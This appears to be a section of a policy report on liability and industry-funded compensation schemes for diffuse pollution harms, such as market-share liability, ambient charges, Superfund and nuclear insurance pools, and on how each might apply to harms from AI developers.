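Lead paint raised the same difficulty, because manufacturers used different amounts of lead and entered and left the market over about a century. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to apply the rule to lead paint in 1997, but Wisconsin's allowed its own risk-based version in 2005. Hawaii allowed liability based on market share for a contaminated blood product. Courts have not always required identical products, but they have generally wanted each unit sold to carry about the same risk.

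### Proving harm to a population

Courts can use market shares to divide damages among polluters, but the plaintiff must still prove the total. New Hampshire had about 250,000 private well owners and had not tested all their wells, so its experts used data on tested wells and 1,584 sites with known leaks to estimate that 5,590 wells serving 16,276 people contained more than 13 parts per billion of MTBE.

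Exxon called this "Trial by Formula", a phrase the US Supreme Court had used in 2011 when it rejected a class action against Walmart. Dellinger and colleagues objected that the state had recovered money for 287 wells that nobody had dug yet. They also argued that MTBE reached groundwater because particular filling stations and junkyards had spilled it. Without a list of wells, they said, Exxon could not show who was at fault for any of them.

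The trial judge had already rejected a similar argument that Exxon based on other class actions. Those cases mostly involved many people with separate claims, whereas New Hampshire was suing as trustee of all the state's water for one injury to one resource. The judge added that testing every well over time would take longer than anyone now alive will live. This reasoning works well for setting total damages, since a sample can be used to estimate the total without identifying which wells are affected. It works less well for the owners of those wells, who benefit only if the state spends the money on testing and treatment. The state supreme court overturned an order meant to ensure that it would.

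The US Supreme Court has not ruled out statistical proof for groups of private plaintiffs. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it let workers at a pork plant use an average to prove their unpaid time, because their employer had not recorded how long each worker took to put on protective gear. Legislatures can go further. Japan did this with a statute presuming that pollution had caused certain illnesses in certain districts.

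Before a US federal court has any power to decide a private plaintiff's case, the plaintiff must be able to trace the injury to the defendant, as Foley & Lardner's *Unable to Individually Trace PFAS to Manufacturers* explained. Kevin Hardwick, an Ohio firefighter, sued ten manufacturers of PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals" found in most people's blood. A federal judge allowed him to represent nearly all of Ohio's 11.8 million residents, but an appeals court ended the suit in November 2023. The court complained that Hardwick had rarely described what any one company did, according to Claims Journal's *3M, DuPont Defeat Massive Class Action over Forever Chemicals* (2023). His case therefore ended before he could rely on market shares.

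He sued again in 2024, over two older chemicals made largely by the three manufacturers he named. According to National Law Review's *Hardwick PFAS Case and Potential Class of 11 Million People Is Back* (2026), the judge let this suit proceed on 20 March 2026 and immediately asked the appeals court to review that decision. The new suit is much closer to the DES cases because it involves a few makers and two named substances instead of a family of more than 15,000.

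AI would make some group claims easier to bring and others harder. If one model rejects thousands of loan applicants because of the same flaw, their claims all raise the same question. If a chatbot gives every user a different answer, the developer can argue that each conversation needs its own trial. Claims about how the developer trained or tested the model avoid much of this problem, because that work was the same for everyone. A statistical claim also suits harms that show up only in a group. For example, a moderation system might remove more posts by one ethnic group than by another, though nobody can say which particular posts would otherwise have stayed up.

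### Charging every firm for the total

Farm run-off has no pipe on which to put a meter. Fertiliser washes off hundreds of fields when it rains, and an inspector can measure only how much has reached the lake. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed using that single measurement to charge every farm. Under an ambient charge, if the total pollution is x and the target is x̄, each farm pays

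t(x − x̄)

and when pollution falls below the target, the same formula pays money to the farms.

To see what t should be, let farm i release eᵢ kilograms and earn a profit πᵢ(eᵢ), which at first rises with eᵢ because preventing run-off costs money. The total is x = e₁ + … + eₙ, and it does damage D(x). Society does best when it maximises total profit minus damage:

π₁(e₁) + … + πₙ(eₙ) − D(x)

Pollution is at its best level when the last kilogram from each farm adds as much to that farm's profit as it adds to the damage, so πᵢ′(eᵢ) = D′(x). A farm facing the charge maximises πᵢ(eᵢ) − t(x − x̄), where x̄ is the target. One more kilogram from that farm raises x by one kilogram whatever its neighbours do, so its bill rises by t, and it pollutes up to the point where πᵢ′(eᵢ) = t. The charge therefore leads to the best level of pollution only if t equals D′(x) at that level, which is the full marginal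 damage. The target is a constant, so it affects how much the farms pay but not how much they pollute.

Each farm should pay the full t, because dividing it among the farms would greatly weaken their incentive to prevent pollution. Suppose there are ten farms, each extra kilogram does $100 of damage, and preventing the first kilogram costs a farm $10, the second $20, and so on. At t = $100, each farm prevents 10 kilograms. If the government charged each farm a tenth of the damage, t would be $10 and each would prevent only one.

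Because every farm pays the full rate, the government collects far more for each extra kilogram than the damage that kilogram causes. An extra kilogram does $100 of harm but raises all ten bills by $100, so the farms pay $1,000. With n farms, they pay n times the damage. They pay nothing if they hit the target exactly. But if a storm leaves the total 5 kilograms over, each owes $500, and together they pay $5,000 for $500 of damage, even though some may have done everything right.

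The regulator can apply this charge without knowing how much of each farm's run-off reaches the lake. If only half of a farm's run-off does, an extra kilogram raises that farm's bill by only $50, which is the correct price. The farmer does need to know that share, though, and in a large catchment the effects of weather may hide one farm's effect on the total. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat's proposal, mentioned earlier, applies the same idea in court by making each polluter liable for all of the harm above the level that would have remained with reasonable care.

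Laboratory tests of these charges have gone fairly well. In experiments that John Spraggon published in 2002, volunteers played the polluters, and groups came close to the target under charges that varied with their total pollution. A flat fine for missing the target did worse. Within the groups, some people cut too much while others left the work to them. François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas (2005) found that a tax alone worked well when the players' pollution also harmed each other, but that adding payments for beating the target left the players worse off than no policy.

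Such payments are risky mainly because polluters can cooperate. If the ten farmers agree on a plan, preventing one kilogram is worth $1,000 to them as a group, so each farm would prevent 100 kilograms when 10 would be best. Gregory Poe and colleagues, including Segerson, saw this kind of overshooting in 2004 when they let players talk to each other. Anke Reichhuber and colleagues reported similar signs of collusion in a 2009 game with Ethiopian farmers who harvest forest honey. In that game, a high tax without payments worked best.

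Governments have hardly used the ambient charge. The closest example is in Florida, where a 1994 law taxed each acre of farmland in an area south of Lake Okeechobee. The tax was to rise every four years until 2006 unless the area as a whole cut its phosphorus run-off by more than 25%. Phosphorus run-off fell by much more than that. But the law also required each farm to adopt practices that reduce run-off, so the fall is weak evidence of what the tax alone would have done.

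### Fingerprints and watermarks

Chemists can sometimes trace pollution to its maker, and then neither of these tools is needed. Crude oils contain long-lasting molecules in proportions that vary from field to field, so a laboratory can compare a slick with oil from a suspected ship. Older PFAS manufacturing produced a mixture of branched and straight molecules, while a newer process makes almost entirely straight ones. These differences arise as the chemicals form, so they don't depend on the polluter's cooperation.

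A watermark in AI output is different because the developer has to put it there. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two lists, and the model slightly favours words from one of them. If the lists are equal in size, a 200-word passage without the watermark should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A passage with 140 exceeds that average by almost six times the margin, which would practically never happen by chance. If each developer had its own key, the test would also identify the developer.

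Rewriting a watermarked passage, by hand or with another model, removes much of the signal. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can also run it without watermarking. Provenance records, which are signed data attached to a file saying what made it, can carry more detail, but a screenshot doesn't preserve them. AI output is therefore often like MTBE in a filling station's tank, because nobody can recover after the harm what its maker knew when it left. Some laws now require developers to mark AI content, which will help with output that nobody tries to disguise.

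Developers would have more legal incentive to watermark their output under California's rule than under New York's. Under California's rule, a developer could try to clear itself by showing that a harmful item lacked its watermark. Courts would have to allow for people removing watermarks, or a developer could escape liability by using one that barely works. New York's rule ignores proof about the individual case, so a missing watermark would not help a developer there.

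### What an AI version would need

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models use similar methods, and some harms may take years to appear. Lior adds that the threat of such liability would encourage companies to document what they release, but acknowledges that courts have mostly confined the doctrine to DES and required the products to be interchangeable.

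AI models are interchangeable in that a spammer can replace one with another in an afternoon, but probably not in the sense that matters to courts. DES makers could not make the drug safer without changing its formula, whereas AI developers choose how a model responds to dangerous requests and how much they test it. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market and are charged by market share. The first two each cause one harmful incident per million uses, and the third causes six. The third would cause 60% of the harm and pay for 20% of it, while the first would pay for twice the harm it caused. The third would also have less reason to make its model safer. If it prevented $1 million of harm, its own bill would fall by only $200,000, and its two competitors would save the other $800,000.

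Wisconsin's version, which weighs the risk each company created, fits AI better. It would require independent tests of each model's tendency to cause the particular harm. Market shares alone seem more reasonable where the harm comes mainly from volume, since a thousand junk pages clutter a website about as much whichever model wrote them. In either case, the plaintiff would still have to show that each developer had done something wrong, unless a legislature made liability strict.

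The measure of "market share" would also greatly affect how much each developer pays. The DES courts counted sales of a drug for one purpose. The equivalent for AI could be users, revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers usually bill for. In the invented example below, one developer runs a popular free chatbot, one sells coding tools to businesses, and one runs a cheap service for bulk text. Together they owe $10 million.

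| Developer | Share of users | Share of tokens | Share of revenue | Range of possible bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 70% | 20% | 30% | $2 million to $7 million |
| Coding tools | 10% | 60% | 60% | $1 million to $6 million |
| Bulk text | 20% | 20% | 10% | $1 million to $2 million |

Tokens are the closest match to pills sold, but only if the count leaves out irrelevant uses, as Mosk left out DES sold for purposes other than preventing miscarriage. If the harm were junk articles, most of the coding company's tokens should not count. Dividing liability by revenue would charge a developer more for having expensive products, and dividing it by number of users would count somebody who asks one question a month the same as a company that generates thousands of pages a day. A legislature could choose the measure in advance, as Vermont and New York have done for greenhouse gases,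 and require developers to report it.

Models that anyone can download would be missing from all three columns, because their developers often do not know who is running them or how much text they produce. Under *Brown*, the victims would bear those models' share of the loss. An ambient charge would not require knowing each developer's share, but it would require a reliable measure of the total harm and a list of developers large enough for their own choices to affect that total. The remaining developers would also have to pay in full for whatever harm the downloaded models added.

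## How do cleanup and compensation funds paid for by industry work?

When some of the companies behind a harm have closed or cannot be found, a victim whose damages are divided by market share cannot collect the part those companies owed. An industry-funded pool avoids this by collecting a levy from a whole industry and using it to pay victims or cleanup crews, so nobody has to match a payer with a victim. Governments have run such pools for toxic waste, oil spills, air pollution and nuclear accidents. The pools differ in what they charge for and how much proof claimants must provide.

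| | Superfund taxes | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Japan's 1973 compensation law | Price-Anderson nuclear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Refineries, oil importers, and makers and importers of chemicals | Refineries and oil importers | Emitters of sulphur oxides, and vehicle owners | Owners of nuclear reactors |
| Rate | 18 cents a barrel; $0.44 to $9.74 a ton of chemical | 9 cents a barrel, until the tax lapsed | An amount per unit of sulphur oxides, set to cover the year's bill | Premiums for $500 million of insurance, then up to about $166 million a reactor after an accident |
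| Who can draw on it | Mainly the EPA | Government responders, and people and firms with losses | Certified patients | People harmed by a nuclear accident |
| What they must show | That the site qualifies for cleanup | That the loss came from the spill | Illness, and time spent in a listed district | That the accident caused the loss |
| Position now | Oil tax permanent; chemical tax ends in 2031 | Tax expired on 31 December 2025 | Closed to new patients since 1988 | Runs to the end of 2065 |

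### Taxes that lapse

The Superfund taxes pay mainly for sites where the EPA cannot find a solvent company to hold liable. Until 1995 there were three taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Refineries and importers paid 9.7 cents on each barrel of oil, chemical companies paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, and large corporations paid 0.12% of their income above $2 million. Congress chose oil and chemicals because they were common sources of contamination. The income tax applied even to companies that had never handled a hazardous substance.

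Congress let all three taxes lapse at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the EPA had spent the money left in the fund. General taxpayers then covered most of the cost, and Congress gave the programme less. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that annual funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, adjusted for inflation. Over the same period, the number of sites where crews finished building the cleanup works fell by about 84%. Some of that fall may reflect harder sites, but money was certainly short. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) described a backlog of dozens of sites, which the EPA cleared only after Congress provided $3.5 billion in 2021.

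Congress also restored two of the taxes. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double the old rates and runs until the end of 2031. The oil tax returned permanently in January 2023 and rises with inflation. The government overestimated the early receipts. It had forecast about $2.5 billion for fiscal 2024 but had $1.2 billion to spend. The chemical tax brought in $473 million against a forecast of almost $1.7 billion. Importers must calculate how much taxed chemical each product contains, and a trade association suggested that some may have stopped importing certain products to avoid this.

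Receipts have since recovered to about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*. But Congress responded to this revenue by cutting the ordinary Superfund appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* shows falling by 47%, to $283 million. The taxes have therefore moved much of the cost from taxpayers to industry, which was one of their purposes, but have added less to the cleanup budget than they have raised.

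Chemical companies want Congress to repeal their tax. The American Chemistry Council's *Why the Superfund Excise Tax on Chemicals Should Be Repealed* argues that the Council's members own very few of the sites and already pay to clean those up. A company can pay twice, once for its own site and again through the tax. The usual defence of the tax is that some companies will be bankrupt by the time anyone finds their waste, so it collects from them while they still have money.

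The oil spill fund has had the same trouble with expiry dates. Congress created the fund in 1986 and gave it most of its present powers in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The Coast Guard can spend the money immediately and recover it from the spiller later. People who lost property or earnings can claim from the fund if the spiller refuses to pay or does not settle within 90 days. They have to show that the spill caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless.

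In most cases, the law also caps what a spiller owes. A company that has paid more than its cap can ask the fund for the difference, so the tax partly works as insurance for companies that spill oil. Congress limits the fund's spending on one spill to $1.5 billion, up from $1 billion originally.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 showed how small that limit is. The well released more than 100 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico. The cap on economic damages from an offshore rig was then $75 million, on top of cleanup costs, but BP agreed to waive it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) puts the total paid by BP and the other companies at about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, or 67 times what the fund could have spent. The companies paid this directly, but a smaller driller would probably have gone bankrupt, leaving most of the victims'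 losses uncompensated.

The oil spill tax lapsed from 1994 to 2006 and again during 2019. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirms that it expired for a third time on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser reported in June 2026 that it was still lapsed. This lapse matters less than Superfund's because the oil spill fund had $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 and was earning more in interest than it spent.

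The tax also has a gap. In 2011 the IRS concluded that crude from oil sands did not count as taxable crude oil, yet the fund still pays to clean it up when it spills. A levy on AI developers could easily have a similar gap. If it applied only to companies with large revenues, its fund might have to cover harm done with free, downloadable models whose developers had paid nothing into it.

### Flat fees and leaking fuel tanks

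The main weakness of a flat levy is that a firm owes the same amount however careful it is. At 9 cents a barrel, a tanker bringing in a million barrels owed $90,000, whether its hull was sound or rusting. In Shavell's model, a firm that pays for its own harm minimises x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. If a fund pays for the harm and charges every firm a fixed fee F, the firm minimises x + F, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care. Insurers call this moral hazard.

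Superfund and the oil spill fund largely preserve the incentive to prevent pollution because the government can still sue the polluter. Their levies weaken that incentive mainly for firms that expect to reach a liability cap or go bankrupt. Many state funds for petrol stations gave owners much fuller protection, and economists have measured the effect of that protection.

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for a leak. Most states set up funds to help them, usually financed by a small fee on each gallon of fuel. A station with a 30-year-old steel tank paid the same fee per gallon as one with a new tank. When Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, tank owners there had to turn to private insurers, which based premiums on each tank's age, construction and leak detection.

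In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records from individual stations to estimate that the switch to private insurance cut the number of leaks by more than 20%. By their estimate, it prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage, or roughly $130,000 a leak. Owners had closed or replaced their most leak-prone tanks before the tanks failed.

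Suppose a state fund charges every station $1,000 a year, while an insurer charges $500 a year for a new double-walled tank and $5,000 for an old steel one. Replacing the old tank would save the owner $4,500 a year under the insurance but nothing under the state fund.

The Michigan estimate depends on reported leaks, and owners who fear higher premiums have a reason not to report them, so some of the fall could be due to missing reports. Still, the explanation about old tanks fits what the insurers were charging for.

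Yin, Kunreuther and Alexander Pfaff compared insurance with other policies in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011). They argued that fines after a leak do little to deter small gas stations, which can declare bankruptcy, and that safety rules do little when there are too few inspectors to visit every station. An insurer has a reason to inspect the stations because its own money is at risk. It also needs to know what makes a leak likely. Tank insurers could look at a tank's age and wall thickness, but nobody yet has such a simple list of risk factors for an AI model.

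### Fewer payers for the same patients

Japan based its levy on how much each factory polluted, so a factory could reduce its bill by polluting less. In 1972 a court held six companies jointly liable for residents' asthma in the industrial city of Yokkaichi, and many other cities had similar air pollution. Parliament passed the Pollution-Related Health Damage Compensation Law in 1973, partly to spare patients and companies a long series of lawsuits.

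Patients qualified if they had chronic bronchitis, asthma, asthmatic bronchitis or emphysema and had lived or worked for long enough in a listed district. There were eventually 41 such districts. The law paid medical costs and a disability allowance of up to 80% of the average wage for the patient's age and sex. Patients did not have to prove that smoke had caused their particular illness, which the patients in the cancer town cannot do, so the law also paid some people who would have been ill anyway.

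Factories and power stations paid 80% of the cost through a levy on their sulphur oxide emissions, and a tax on vehicles covered the other 20%. Emitters in the listed districts paid nine times as much per unit as those elsewhere. Where doctors could trace a disease to one company's pollutant, as with the mercury poisoning at Minamata, that company paid its victims directly.

The government set the levy each year to cover the bill. Leaving aside the regional rates, if patients need B in total and all factories together emit E, the rate is B/E, and a factory that emits eᵢ pays

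B × eᵢ / E

A factory with a small share of total emissions saves almost the full rate, B/E, for each unit it cuts, so it has a good reason to cut. But if every factory halves its emissions, E also halves, the rate doubles, and each factory pays the same as before. If the bill is ¥100 billion and total emissions fall from a million tonnes to 250,000, the rate rises from ¥100,000 a tonne to ¥400,000, and a factory that has cut its emissions by three-quarters saves nothing.

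Sulphur emissions fell steeply, partly because of direct regulation, but the number of patients rose to nearly 100,000 because asthma and bronchitis last for years and new patients kept qualifying. Factories were increasingly paying for illnesses that were caused by older smoke or traffic, or were unrelated to pollution, while companies that had closed paid nothing.

Industry campaigned against the scheme, and Parliament amended the law in 1987. Since March 1988 the government has accepted no new patients with these respiratory diseases, though existing patients keep their benefits. The government also now bases part of the levy on each factory's emissions between 1982 and 1986. Because factories can't change their past emissions, this part of the levy provides stable revenue but no incentive to pollute less.

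People who fell ill later had to rely on lawsuits again. Asthma patients in Tokyo sued the national and city governments and seven carmakers, and in the 2007 settlement the carmakers contributed ¥3.3 billion to patients' medical costs. The 1973 law was generous to people who would probably have lost in court, but it lasted only as long as industry was willing to pay. A levy on junk articles written by AI could follow the same course, since old articles would stay online and keep causing harm after developers had reduced their output.

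### Reactor owners who insure each other

US utilities were unwilling to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). In response, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for an accident and required operators to insure themselves up to a set amount. The government originally promised to pay up to $500 million beyond that.

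Today each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, whoever was at fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, puts this second layer at about $13 billion. At the rates in force since late 2023, about $166 million for each of roughly 95 reactors, it comes to nearly $16 billion. Owners would pay in instalments of about $25 million a year per reactor. If damages exceed both layers, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

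The first layer rewards care, because the pool appears to price each site separately and carefully. The second layer is a flat charge, but operators pay it only after an accident, so each has a reason to worry about the others. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how operators respond by inspecting each other's plants and sharing good practice through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to federal regulators, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Such mutual policing probably depends on having few operators, each of which could cost the others a lot of money.

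The pool is hard to judge by its claims record because the United States has had only one major accident at a commercial reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and nobody has ever used the second layer. About 2,000 people who blamed later illnesses on the accident lost in court because they could not show that they had received enough radiation. The Act makes it easier to win after an accident that regulators declare "extraordinary", but they decided that Three Mile Island was not one. Even after an extraordinary accident, a patient would have to prove causation. Nuclear insurance therefore offers victims of a diffuse harm much less than Japan's law does, although its pool is far larger.

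The liability limit is also a subsidy, because operators do not insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy is uncertain because such rare accidents are hard to price. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at more than $20 million a year for each reactor, whereas the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

### Proposals for AI

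*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank deposits. These would pay people whose lawsuits would fail because nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, or whose cases would be too expensive or complicated to bring. The AI industry would fund the schemes in advance, with separate ones for fields such as health and finance. A claimant who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

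Erdélyi and Erdélyi want each company's contribution to depend on its risk instead of being flat, which could change developers' conduct. They suggest estimating what victims could have won in court. But the schemes are for harms that nobody foresaw, and it is difficult to charge a company for those in advance. In practice, the fee might depend on sales, which would make the fund resemble the tank funds.

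The proposal would also make negligence harder to prove. Under a common test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The proposal would add the social benefit of AI to the company's side of this comparison. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million test that would have prevented $3 million of expected harm. A court would ordinarily find the developer negligent, but not if it credited the model with $5 million of social benefit. This seems a mistake, since the model would have been just as useful after the test. The victim might have no claim on the fund either, because the harm was foreseeable.

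*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers compensation for AI harms that cross borders, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot that a company in Southeast Asia has built on an American model. It draws on nuclear treaties and on the international funds that compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault. The paper sets out principles for a global scheme, including strict liability and pooled funds, but deliberately does not design one, so we can't tell how its levy would affect developers.

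Tran identifies a likely problem with the incentives. Governments backed vaccine funds because they wanted vaccines to reach people quickly. Companies develop AI largely for profit, and if governments guaranteed compensation, the companies could keep the gains and leave taxpayers with the losses. Nuclear treaties also place all liability on the operator of the plant, which is usually a large company. A small firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could not cover that liability, and Tran doubts that anyone could agree on who should be liable.

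A no-fault scheme would help the user of the medical chatbot, who has a recognisable injury, but it would not help much with the gradual decline of reliable information, another of Tran's examples. Japan could certify victims by listing four diseases and 41 districts, but nobody has a comparable way to certify people harmed by worse information.

Trout's proposal would probably do the most to change developers' conduct, but it would cover the fewest harms. It applies to events that cause catastrophic losses, or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be strictly liable, and it would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. A company can't pay more than it has, so a high cap backed by insurance would leave victims better off than unlimited liability that nobody could collect.

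Trout expects the insurers to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power, and then to inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules. Regular premiums would also affect companies that underestimate their own risks, because they would have to pay now, based on an outsider's estimate, instead of discounting a disaster that may never come. The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on pricing. Nuclear insurers have inspected the same plants for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times during a policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that policy limits protect insurers from catastrophic losses. Premiums therefore do not cover the losses that worry people most.

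For risks too large to insure, Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government provide cover and charge developers according to their risk. With no past claims to base the fee on, the proposal would set it by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. The fee matters because a free guarantee can encourage carelessness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports evidence of this from the US government's backing for terrorism insurance.

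The companion paper proposes returning the fees to the industry for safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many contributors. If four companies each give $1 million, the project receives (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = $16 million, but if one company gives $4 million, it receives (√4)² = $4 million. This method would help fund research that every company needs but none wants to pay for alone. Returning the money would weaken the fee's effect if companies spent it on work they would have done anyway.

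Other proposals would raise money for general purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, in which technology companies would help pay for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. It also describes a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Neither requires measuring a particular harm, so both are easier to set up than a compensation scheme. But the one-time tax would cost a company the same however it behaved afterwards.

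The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) proposes financing such funds with money that technology companies already pay in legal settlements. Its example is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission over privacy violations. That was less than a month of the company's revenue, and its share price rose after the announcement. The federation wants state attorneys general and judges to direct settlement money to digital literacy, consumer education, independent researchers and enforcement instead of general budgets.

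Changing where a fine goes does not change what the company pays, so the plan could affect conduct only through what the money buys. Digital literacy classes might help people cope with misinformation but would not make a developer more careful. Hiring researchers and investigators might, because it would raise the chance of catching a company. If a violation carries a $5 billion fine and the chance of being caught rises from 10% to 20%, the expected fine doubles from $500 million to $1 billion.

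The plan depends on enforcers proving that a company broke the law, or building a strong enough case that the company settles. Much slop and misinformation is legal, so a fund that relies on settlements would collect nothing for those harms. Even a crude levy on AI companies would raise some money.

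## Does liability make firms more careful, and what happens when they cannot pay?

Facebook could pay a $5 billion penalty out of a month's revenue, but many firms that cause harm cannot pay for it. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Assarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura for Superfund sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim (Akey and Appel 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*). The unpaid part becomes an orphan share. The prospect of bankruptcy also affects how much a firm spends on preventing harm.

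### A $20 million firm with a $500 million risk

Suppose a judgment-proof firm, one that cannot pay for all the harm it may do, is worth $20 million and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the firm can lose at most $20 million in an accident, so its own expected loss is $400,000 a year, and it disregards the other $480 million of harm because others would bear it.

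Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the firm only $200,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. In Shavell's model, a firm worth less than the harm it could cause minimises x + p(x)w instead of x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm and w is what the firm is worth. Here w is 4% of h, so the firm will pay at most 4 cents to prevent each dollar of expected harm.

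Courts cannot make up for the injurers who escape liability by awarding higher damages, because a $5 billion judgment takes the same $20 million from this firm as a $500 million one. Strict liability also stops discouraging production that does more harm than good. If the firm earns $1 million a year before accidents, staying open is still profitable for its owners even though it causes $10 million of expected harm each year.

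Owners can deliberately make the problem worse. If they take $15 million in dividends out of a $20 million firm, the most it can lose falls to $5 million. A large company can also put dangerous work into a small subsidiary or hire a small contractor to do it. Liability also builds up when harm is slow to appear. A $20 million firm that does $10 million of harm a year could pay for any single year, but if the harm takes 25 years to appear, it will owe $250 million.

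### Strict state laws and small firms

Many US states passed their own versions of Superfund, but only some made liability strict, so economists could compare them. In a 1999 version of their work, Anna Alberini and David Austin used state totals of accidental pollution releases from 1987 to 1995 to study the effect of these laws. A simple comparison could mislead, since a state with many spills may be more likely to pass a strict law. They found that strict liability reduced spills only when they modelled each state's choice of law, so the result depends on that model being right.

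*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability made releases both rarer and less severe. But in states with strict liability, small firms were associated with more releases. Large companies may have handed their riskiest work to firms with little to lose, or small firms may have taken less care. State totals cannot separate these explanations because they do not track jobs from one company to another. Either way, strict liability seems to have reduced releases on average while leaving some of the danger with the firms least able to pay for the damage.

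### Shielding parent companies

A parent company normally risks only what it has invested in a subsidiary. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable for a subsidiary's Superfund sites if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Other courts held parents liable only for abusing the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent is now liable only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

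The ruling changed the law for only about half the plants in the country, which makes it a useful natural experiment. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions where parents already had it, before and after the ruling. They used the toxic releases that plants owned by 6,953 parents reported to the EPA from 1994 to 2003, and controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals.

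In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. They also did 15% to 17% less to prevent pollution through production changes, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution probably came from spending less on prevention. The effect was strongest in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the judgment-proof problem predicts, since a parent's liability makes little difference when the subsidiary can cover its own liabilities.

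Companies reported these figures themselves, although an EPA audit found them accurate to within about 3% in most industries. The figures measure pounds of waste, not the damage it did. The EPA may also have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to bankruptcy, so weaker enforcement could explain part of the increase. The 5% and 9% figures don't measure the full effect of liability, because the subsidiaries were still liable and other waste laws still applied to them.

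### Making Texas drillers post bonds

An oil well that isn't plugged at the end of its life can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a driller with few assets can walk away and leave the state to pay. Texas addressed this with financial assurance, which requires a firm to show, before it may operate, that it can pay for harm. A law passed in June 2001 required every oil and gas operator to post a bond or equivalent. The driller pays a premium for the bond, and the insurer or bank that issues it promises to pay if the driller does not.

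Many of these drillers were tiny, and a fifth took in less than about $27,000 a year. Bond issuers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), so financially weak or careless firms faced the highest premiums.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bonding rule by using its gradual introduction in Texas. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose their month, and Boomhower could compare drillers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded.

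The rule also drove firms out of the industry. In the year it took effect, the share of operators leaving rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. The increase was almost entirely among smaller firms.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
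| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Each year in the table runs from March to the following February. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive drilling that may have been doing more harm than good stopped altogether.

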